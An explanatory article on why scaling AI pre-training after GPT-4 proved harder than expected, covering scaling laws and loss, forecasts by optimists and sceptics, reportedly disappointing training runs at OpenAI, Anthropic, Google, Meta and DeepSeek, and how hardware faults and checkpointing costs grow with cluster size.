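# Why scaling up AI training after GPT-4 proved harder than expected

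## What is scaling, and what did optimists expect after GPT-4?

Scaling means improving a model by training it with more adjustable numbers, more text and more computation. It produced much of the progress up to 2023 in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, many people in the field expected further tenfold increases in computing power to arrive more or less on schedule, each with a matching jump in ability. But some very large training runs reportedly disappointed, and developers moved much of their effort into a different kind of training. OpenAI's measurements of its own models show the first stage of training improving slowly through 2025, then faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the later pace at about seven times the earlier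 one.

### How a language model is made

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models of 2022 already had more than 500 billion parameters.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over a very large body of text, which for recent models means trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token.

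Continuing a text well takes a good deal of knowledge, though it looks trivial. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave two examples in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to get the sum right. To continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary is out of the room, it has to keep track of what Mary still believes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence this one process produces.

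Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as a web page might. Post-training is all the training after that. For GPT-4 it meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train it to give helpful ones. Since 2024 post-training has also included large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which produces reasoning models.

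Pre-training gives a model knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it, according to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). In 2023, pre-training was much the more important stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Until about September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more computation in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). So when people in 2023 spoke of scaling, they nearly always meant scaling pre-training.

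### Log-perplexity and the scaling law

Developers track pre-training with a single number, the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss or just the loss. A lower number is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the token's score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.10 gives a score of 2.30. A better model that assigned 0.20 would score 1.61, and a probability of 1 would score zero. The log-perplexity is the average score across all tokens. If the model gave "really" 0.05 and "like" 0.40, the three scores are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and their average is 2.07. Undoing the logarithm gives about 8, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

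The test text must not be in the model's training data. Scores also depend on which text the developer picks and how the model splits it into tokens, so the blogger thezvi (2026) warns against comparing them across companies in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The scores are most informative within one family of models.

The other quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

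In 2020 a group led from OpenAI found that loss and compute are related in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss of each. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the results fell on straight lines. The proportions of the network, such as its depth against its width, hardly mattered. Most later work writes the relation with an added constant:

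L = E + A / C^a

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to measured runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove because language is not fully predictable. For example, many words can sensibly follow "I really like". The loss above E is the reducible loss, which more compute can reduce.

If, for example, the exponent a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If E is 1.50 and the reducible part is 0.50, the total falls from 2.00 to 1.95 after the first tenfold increase and to 1.90 after the second. Diminishing returns were part of the theory from the beginning, and Kaplan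 and colleagues state them explicitly.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the 0.05 exponent using a formula without the floor E, so it describes the decline in the whole loss. If you subtract a floor first, the same decline is a larger share of what is left, which gives a higher exponent. At 0.15, for instance, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 29%, though the shape of the curve matters more here than the exact figure.

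A developer must also decide how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. They fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and text, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, writes as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, for N parameters and D tokens. They found that the two should grow in proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the text. Parameters and tokens then each grow as the square root of compute, so both terms shrink as powers of compute and the formula approximately reduces to the simpler law above. Existing large models had been trained on far too little text for their size. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the compute behind Gopher, an earlier large model, would have been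 better used on a model a quarter the size with four times the tokens. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

The resulting rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people often prefers a smaller model trained on more tokens per parameter, because it costs less to run.

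A developer usually gets one attempt at training its largest model, so it first fits the scaling law to small runs to predict how the large one should perform. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-4. Shortly after the run began, and without using any partial results, they accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

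That success did a lot for confidence in scaling, but the law is only a curve fitted to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating it as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula forecast the losses poorly, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own version of the law had to fail. Their recipe increased the training text so slowly that, at around 10²⁴ operations, the predicted loss fell below what that much text could support. They called the figure highly uncertain. Hoffmann's recipe eased this contradiction but required much more text.

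### Why a predictable loss does not give a predictable ability

People buy models for their capabilities, which are harder to predict than the loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Amodei told Patel that the loss is "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to foresee when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

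Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that determine whether a program runs or a proof holds may be a tiny fraction of the total. Another is that many tasks are all-or-nothing. Amodei described how a model's chance of answering a sum correctly can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while its test score stays at zero. On long tasks, a modest gain per step can look like a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes twenty steps in a row about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 82% of the time.

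*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to examine why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the listed wrong answers. Once these were taken into account, the share fell to about 40%, and marking each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. This happens because a larger model can also give a wrong answer more probability. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the best wrong one 0.15, so it gets the question right. A larger model that gives them 0.30 and 0.35 gets it wrong, even though it gives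 the correct option a higher probability than the small model did.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend in 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Some evidence suggests that abilities can be predicted. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Most of the forecasts were close, though OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work in which loss and ability correspond closely across model sizes and designs, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. But developers change their data from one generation to the next, and even if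 two models with equal loss have similar abilities, that doesn't show what a model will do at a loss nobody has reached. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that thezvi reprints, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where on the scale particular capabilities would fall.

### What the optimists expected

Scaling laws predicted a model's loss well, but no such law predicted its abilities, so forecasters relied on history. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training compute grew around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) reports that pre-training compute grew by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which matches three steps of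 100. Each step had brought abilities that surprised even the people who built the model. It was natural to guess that a GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute would also bring surprising new abilities. Many expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

These expectations rested on an older belief that the remaining obstacles were practical. Amodei told Patel that when he met Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, just before the company started, Sutskever said to him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that researchers should give models good data and enough room, avoid numerical mistakes and otherwise not interfere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, Amodei and his colleagues had forecast that the trends would continue up to a training cost of $10 billion.

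In September 2023, Amodei estimated in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to have models costing on the order of $1 billion in 2024, and models costing several billion dollars, perhaps ten billion, in 2025. Because chips were also getting faster, he expected compute to grow by more than the hundredfold rise in spending. He thought the scaling laws would probably continue even without better algorithms, and bring improvements that everyone, including him, tended to underestimate. A month earlier, he had said that progress could stall for lack of data or compute, but that he would not bet on either.

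Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the boldest extrapolation in June 2024, in a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. According to the notice for a talk he gave that autumn, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he estimated that computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year and that more efficient algorithms added about another half, for a tenfold yearly gain in what he called effective compute. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work on its own. In his view, models had gone from roughly the ability of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-schooler with GPT-4 in four years. Another jump of that size would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most human knowledge work,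 "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, allowed for three to six orders of magnitude by then and named the supply of data as a serious uncertainty.

The part of that argument about compute rests on measured trends, but the part about ability rests on an analogy with school years, which scaling laws don't measure. The claim that the next four or five tenfold increases in compute would bring gains in ability similar to the last ones was a judgement, because scaling laws are least useful for predicting what a model will be able to do.

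### What the sceptics expected

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic of scaling, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws were observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and might stop holding. He also argued that they did not measure comprehension, which models lacked. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, a price war, and no massive advance. This was a good forecast for pre-training, but it left out reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released that September.

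Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (June 2024) that scaling laws cover perplexity, while the abilities users care about follow no such law. They expected high-quality text to become scarce and commercial pressure to push models towards smaller sizes, and they saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. The same month, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that, on current trends, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. In August, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's timetable depended on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny.

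Optimists and sceptics disagreed mainly about how useful a further fall in loss would be. Few sceptics predicted that the loss curve would depart from its trend in 2024, and few optimists denied that data could run out. Amodei had already told Patel that if a much bigger 2024 model "just wasn't any better" and no change of architecture helped, he would conclude that next-word prediction was putting its weight on the wrong tokens and that developers would have to turn to some form of reinforcement learning.

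About three years later, he told Patel in another conversation that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. He was assessing his own forecast, and he was talking about the abilities of finished models. Those abilities can improve on schedule even if the methods used to achieve them change completely.

### Four things that "scaling has slowed" can mean

A forecast of steady scaling can go wrong in several ways, and people use the same phrase for all of them.

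A training run can fail by breaking down or by finishing with a loss clearly above what its developers predicted. The scaling law may still be sound, because it describes properly trained models, and the fault may lie in the hardware, the software or the training recipe.

A training run can also go as planned, with the loss landing on the predicted curve, and still produce a model less useful than people had hoped for the money. We would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and OpenAI's Orion project, which became GPT-4.5, may be an example. Better engineering would not have helped, though better post-training might have.

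GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to the better returns OpenAI could get at the time from post-training a smaller model. If that is right, the absence of a giant model is not evidence of how well one would have performed.

Finally, developers can run short of chips, electricity, money, text, or the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs. A shortage of chips holds a developer at a lower point on the curve. A shortage of text is worse because the law assumes that data grow along with the model, so a developer who adds compute without new text will get less improvement than the formula predicts.

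These causes overlap. A company that sees weak returns from pre-training has a good reason to move its compute elsewhere, and will then describe the move as a choice. From outside, all four causes look much the same, because in each case the next flagship model arrives late or is smaller than people expected. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know the loss the developer predicted, the loss it got, and the compute and data it had available. Companies rarely publish these. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training compute, citing competition and safety.

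## Which large training runs are reported to have failed or disappointed?

Most of what outsiders know about troubled training runs comes from journalists quoting unnamed employees. In the table below, "confirmed" means the company said it on the record, "reported" means a news organisation attributed it to people with inside knowledge, and "rumour" means someone asserted it without giving a source. Some projects have two grades because a company may confirm that a model exists without saying why it is late.

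| Project | What reportedly went wrong | Standing | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (OpenAI, 2023) | Missed its efficiency goals | Reported | Probably a failed run | Dropped |
| Orion (OpenAI, 2023–25) | Large runs hit new problems and fell short of hopes | Problems reported; release confirmed | Weak return, perhaps after a failed run | Released as GPT-4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic, 2024) | Gained too little for its size and cost | Non-release confirmed; reason reported and disputed | Weak return | Never released |
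| The next Gemini (Google, late 2024) | Fell below internal expectations | Reported | Weak return | Probably Gemini 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, 2025) | Improved too little to justify a release | Model confirmed; reason reported | Unclear | Not released |
| R2 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Would not train successfully on Huawei chips | Reported | Failed run | Training moved to Nvidia chips |
| Unnamed OpenAI run (2025) | Failed completely | Rumour | Failed run, if it happened | Unknown |
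| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google, 2026) | Months late, weak at coding | Delay reported; cancellation a rumour | Unclear | Google moved on to Gemini 4 |

### Arrakis and Orion

The earliest and weakest case is Arrakis, a model that OpenAI had abandoned, according to an October 2023 report by The Information, a technology news site. As Fortune summarised the story, Arrakis was meant to let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply, but it failed to meet expectations and OpenAI scrapped it by the middle of the year. Some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, were disappointed because they had hoped to see that OpenAI could produce new models quickly. OpenAI has not published an account of the project. If the reported account is accurate, Arrakis provides little evidence about scaling, because a missed efficiency target is a poor guide to what happens when a developer adds compute.

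In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal gave a different account, describing Arrakis as a test of a new design for Orion, the model OpenAI then intended as GPT-5. The test ran slowly, which suggested that a full-sized run would be very long and expensive. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have tried out a design meant to be efficient for both purposes. But if Arrakis was a test for Orion, counting the two as separate failures may count one event twice.

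In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's had been over GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was better at language tasks but not reliably better at coding. The article also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion was already about as capable as GPT-4 when it was only a fifth of the way through training, a favourable detail that later retellings often left out. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had not met the company's hopes and that, as of late summer, it had struggled with kinds of coding questions it had not been trained on.

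The Wall Street Journal's article the following month made the strongest claims. According to its sources, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for the project, each of which ran into new problems and fell short of what researchers wanted. One problem was that the training data was less varied than the team had believed. The newspaper also gave an estimate, drawn from public and private sources, that a six-month run can cost around half a billion dollars in computing. This figure is not a loss that OpenAI had recorded.

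Three news organisations with good access to OpenAI reported that people inside the company were disappointed. Their sources may have overlapped, so the reports may not be fully independent. None of them gave a predicted or actual training loss, so readers can't tell whether a run failed or went as predicted but improved the model less than hoped.

Altman confirmed in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 was the model the company had called Orion. OpenAI released it on 27 February. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and presented it as a step forward in scaling pre-training. But the announcement was unusually hesitant for a flagship. OpenAI released the model as a research preview, said it did not replace the cheaper GPT-4o, and said it had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens,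 thirty times the price of GPT-4o. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service, and it did so in July.

The scores that OpenAI published with the release help explain both the pride and the hesitation:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
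| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test OpenAI listed. It answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, the sort of gain one would expect from a bigger model trained on more text. Human testers also preferred it in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics. It was also much better at repairing software, though GPT-4.5 scored three times as high on a test of freelance programming jobs.

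Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing and seemed to confirm the previous autumn's headlines about the end of scaling. But people were largely comparing it with reasoning models, which did not exist when OpenAI planned Orion, and it was a clear improvement on the older kind of model. This evidence fits a weak return better than a failed run. An earlier attempt at Orion may well have failed outright, and members of the GPT-4.5 team have since spoken publicly about the engineering faults they had to work through, but the run that produced the released model evidently finished, and OpenAI was willing to sell that model.

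### Claude 3.5 Opus

In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its new family, later that year, but it never did. Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost. Anthropic did not comment to Bloomberg, but Dario Amodei had said in a podcast that week that the company still planned to release a 3.5 Opus. The next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

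SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI infrastructure research firm, disputed Bloomberg's account. Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training, performed well and scaled as it should. They said Anthropic kept the model in-house because it was more useful there, writing training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judging Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. By their account, Sonnet improved a good deal while costing about the same to run, so it made little commercial sense to sell the more expensive Opus as well.

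The explanation is plausible, since developers do use large models to teach smaller ones. But Patel and colleagues gave no source for it, and Amodei seemed to contradict at least part of it in January 2025. In an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". His denial may not apply to SemiAnalysis's claim, however, because Anthropic had by then released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. Amodei wrote that the training took place nine to twelve months before the essay, which fits the first version, but SemiAnalysis was writing about the second.

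The two accounts of Opus's quality differ less than their tone suggests. In both, Anthropic finished training the model and then decided not to sell it, and neither includes evidence that the training itself failed. A model can match its scaling curve exactly, as SemiAnalysis claimed, and still be too small an improvement to justify its price, as Bloomberg's sources thought.

Bloomberg's article also reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied that it was pleased with Gemini's progress. The model was probably Gemini 2.0, which Google began releasing that December. If there was a problem, it didn't last. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article that is otherwise scathing about Google, says that a year later Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best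 model in the world.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and DeepSeek R2

Meta, unusually, announced its model before the problems with it became public. In April 2025 it released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active for any one token, and Meta said it already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Some staff doubted that it improved on earlier versions enough to justify a release. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and that the company's new superintelligence laboratory was discussing whether to abandon it. Meta later moved on to a new model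 family called Muse.

It is unclear what kind of disappointment Behemoth was. In an article that July, SemiAnalysis blamed specific design decisions. One was a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, that divided long texts into chunks. This saves computation, but the model may lose track of the text where one chunk ends and the next begins. Another was a change, partway through the run, in how the model assigned tokens to its specialised sub-networks. If SemiAnalysis is right, a better-designed model might have done well with the same compute. Meta has not confirmed the diagnosis. It also reported favourable test results for Behemoth, which suggest the run was not a plain failure, although developers choose which tests to publish.

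Hardware problems reportedly held back DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. After the company became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model, many people expected a successor, R2, by about May. The Information reported in June that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance. In August, sources told the Financial Times that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, and that the company had met persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model), which makes lighter demands on the connections between chips.

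This is the clearest report of a failed run of these cases, and the one least related to scaling laws. DeepSeek had trained its earlier models on Nvidia hardware without such trouble, so the failure seems to have come from the move to different chips and software. Huawei had already trained its own large language models on Ascend chips, so such training was possible. DeepSeek did not confirm the story. That August it released V3.1, which could answer with or without a chain of thought, so there was much less need for the separate line of reasoning models that R2 would have continued.

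### Gemini 3.5 Pro

The best-documented delay of 2026 is Google's. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 16 July that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google worked on its abilities, particularly in coding. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Bloomberg drew on accounts from ten current and former employees, who described frustration among engineers, researchers and managers, and a fear that Google was losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. In late June, Google had updated Gemini's training data to try to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing.

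The story has ten sources, which is a lot for this kind of reporting, and the delay is hardly in doubt, since outsiders had expected the model at Google's developer conference in May. The cause is much less certain. The employees also mentioned the many groups inside Google that have a say in a release, and the work of fitting a model into Search, Maps and YouTube. Google was also discussing the model's capabilities with the US government at the time. Bloomberg reported the results of the data update less than three weeks after it happened. A full pre-training run for a flagship model takes months, so the update was more likely a late stage of training, and its failure is weak evidence about how well the base model had scaled.

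A Google spokesperson said that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners. Three weeks later, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had silently cancelled the model and was promoting Gemini 4 instead. They cited no source for the cancellation. They blamed Google's decline on departures from its reinforcement learning teams and on its habit of selling computing power to competitors, neither of which is a pre-training problem. They also gave Google zero chance of regaining the lead, a forecast that looks too pessimistic because Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models by December.

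The public evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is mainly missed dates. Musk promised Grok 3 for the end of 2024, and it came out in February 2025. He then announced Grok 3.5 for that May, but the company skipped it and released Grok 4 in July. Musk has long set optimistic deadlines in all his businesses, and a two-month delay doesn't show that a training run failed.

### Had OpenAI completed no successful run since GPT-4o?

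The sentence that has done the most to spread the idea that OpenAI had lost the ability to pre-train comes from *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article about Google's AI chips (TPUs) that SemiAnalysis published on 28 November 2025. It says that OpenAI's leading researchers "have not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run that ..." for a new frontier model since GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024.

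People often repeat the claim without its qualifications, but that version is false because OpenAI finished a very large pre-training run for GPT-4.5 and began selling the model nine months after GPT-4o came out. The qualified claim can be true only if one of its adjectives excludes GPT-4.5.

"Broadly deployed" is the most promising criterion. OpenAI first released GPT-4.5 to subscribers on its most expensive individual plan, then over the next two weeks to its other paying customers. It never made GPT-4.5 the standard model in ChatGPT, and outside developers lost access after less than five months. That is a narrow deployment compared with GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used. But OpenAI's deployment of GPT-4.5 was narrow because the model was expensive to run, so it doesn't show whether the training worked.

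Patel and colleagues don't define "successful", which could mean that the run reached its predicted loss, that the model beat its predecessor, or that it earned back its cost. GPT-4.5 met the second standard and almost certainly missed the third. The term "frontier model" is also disputed. *On GPT-4.5* records that Toby Ord objected to OpenAI's statement at release that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. It was the largest model the company had trained, and OpenAI staff had described it as being at the frontier of unsupervised learning. SemiAnalysis could cite OpenAI's statement to leave GPT-4.5 out, but only by using "frontier" in a sense unrelated to the size of the run.

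The article offers the claim as proof of how hard a technical task Google had completed with its chips, so it implicitly treats the absence of a widely used new model as a sign that OpenAI had tried and failed. OpenAI may instead have chosen to spend its compute on reasoning models. The sentence cites no source and doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities. It also seems inconsistent with what the firm had written a year before, when Patel and colleagues put "failures" in quotation marks and complained of journalists armed with "noisy leaks".

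Still, later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. The Information reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was developing a model code-named Shallotpeat partly to fix bugs in its pre-training process. A rumour on AI forums says Shallotpeat was meant to repair an earlier attempt that had failed completely, but nobody has produced good evidence for that. A year later OpenAI published its loss measurements, and thezvi read them as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On that reading, the models most people used through the end of 2025 had base models not much better than GPT-4's. The same measurements put GPT-4.5 about level with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, which would be strange if the GPT-4.5 run had failed.

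SemiAnalysis itself has since changed its assessment. In a July 2026 note to clients, which Kan and colleagues reprinted, it said that OpenAI had "overcome their pre-training issues" and was working on a much larger model. The timing roughly matches OpenAI's measurements, in which the loss Cotra and Denain analysed begins to fall quickly from early 2026. It seems that OpenAI did have trouble with pre-training in 2024 and 2025 but still completed at least one very large run, so the evidence does not support the claim that it could not.

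### How leaks distort the list

A list built from news reports will contain too large a share of failures, because smooth runs are less newsworthy. Suppose developers carry out ten large runs and two fail. If the press has a 50% chance of reporting each failure and a 5% chance of reporting each smooth run, we should expect to read about one failure and 0.4 successes. About 70% of the runs we read about will have failed, although the true share is 20%. These percentages are invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the error. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report is a rare case of a developer reporting a smooth run. It states that training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this received far less attention than the delay of DeepSeek's R2 model.

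People who leak also have their own view of events. An engineer who argued against a design is likely to remember the run that used it as a mistake, and an employee who has left for a competitor may have reasons to think the old company is in decline. Disappointment depends on expectations too, and in late 2024 people at OpenAI were comparing Orion's gains with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a very high standard. Companies have an incentive to sound positive, particularly when they are raising money, so a spokesperson's statement that progress is pleasing is weak evidence either way.

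Repeated coverage makes weak evidence look stronger. Fortune's account of Arrakis and the Reuters and 凤凰网科技 accounts of Gemini 3.5 Pro each rely on a single original report by another outlet, so they add no independent evidence.

The list also leaves out failures that never became public. A developer that stops a run after two weeks, fixes a fault and starts again loses time and money, but outsiders may never hear of it if the final model comes out on schedule. Some companies leak much less than OpenAI, and OpenAI's setbacks also get more coverage because it is prominent. Three of the eight entries in the table are OpenAI's, either because it failed more often than its competitors or because more reporters were covering it. Because of these gaps, nobody can use the list to calculate how often large runs fail, or to show that failures became more common as runs grew.

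## What breaks in the hardware and software when a training run grows?

Companies seldom explain why a model disappointed, but some have published counts of the faults that interrupted training. The most useful come from Meta, which trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

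### Why one chip can stop thousands

The model had 405 billion parameters, far too many for one GPU, so Meta spread each copy over 128 GPUs and trained 128 copies at once. In each step, every copy processes a different share of the text and produces a gradient, a list of the small changes to the parameters that would have improved its predictions. The GPUs average these gradients and apply the same update to every copy. The process is synchronous, meaning no copy can begin the next step until all have finished the current one. If one GPU fails, its part of the average never arrives and the other 16,383 wait. Usually the job has to stop until the faulty server is replaced, then restart. A GPU that slows down can also hold back thousands of others, and it is harder to find because it still works.

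Meta's table attributes 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64%, to faults in the GPUs and their memory, although the report's text gives 58.7%. The table attributes another 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables.

Each chip was quite reliable, with one interruption per 50,000 hours of GPU time, or nearly six years. But if chips fail independently, their failure rates add up, so ten times as many chips means a tenth of the time between failures. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 GPUs would suffer an interruption every half hour and a million GPUs every three minutes. The chance of an hour without an interruption falls from 72% on Meta's cluster to 14% on 100,000 GPUs.

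### Checkpoints and the Young-Daly rule

To avoid losing everything, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and of the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each of them. After a failure it reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Frequent saving takes time away from training, while infrequent saving means more work to repeat. If a save takes time c, the program saves at intervals of t, and failures come every M on average, then

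share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

The second term has a 2 in it because a failure falls, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at t = √(2cM) and gives a loss of √(2c/M). Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule.

With a failure every half hour and a one-minute save, the best interval is just under eight minutes, and the run loses about 26% of its time. If a save takes five seconds, the best interval is a little over two minutes and the loss is about 7%. These figures leave out the time it takes to restart. The table adds a restart of five minutes, using Meta's failure rate throughout:

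| GPUs | Time between failures | Lost with 1-minute saves | Lost with 5-second saves | Also lost to 5-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 44% | 13% | 49% |

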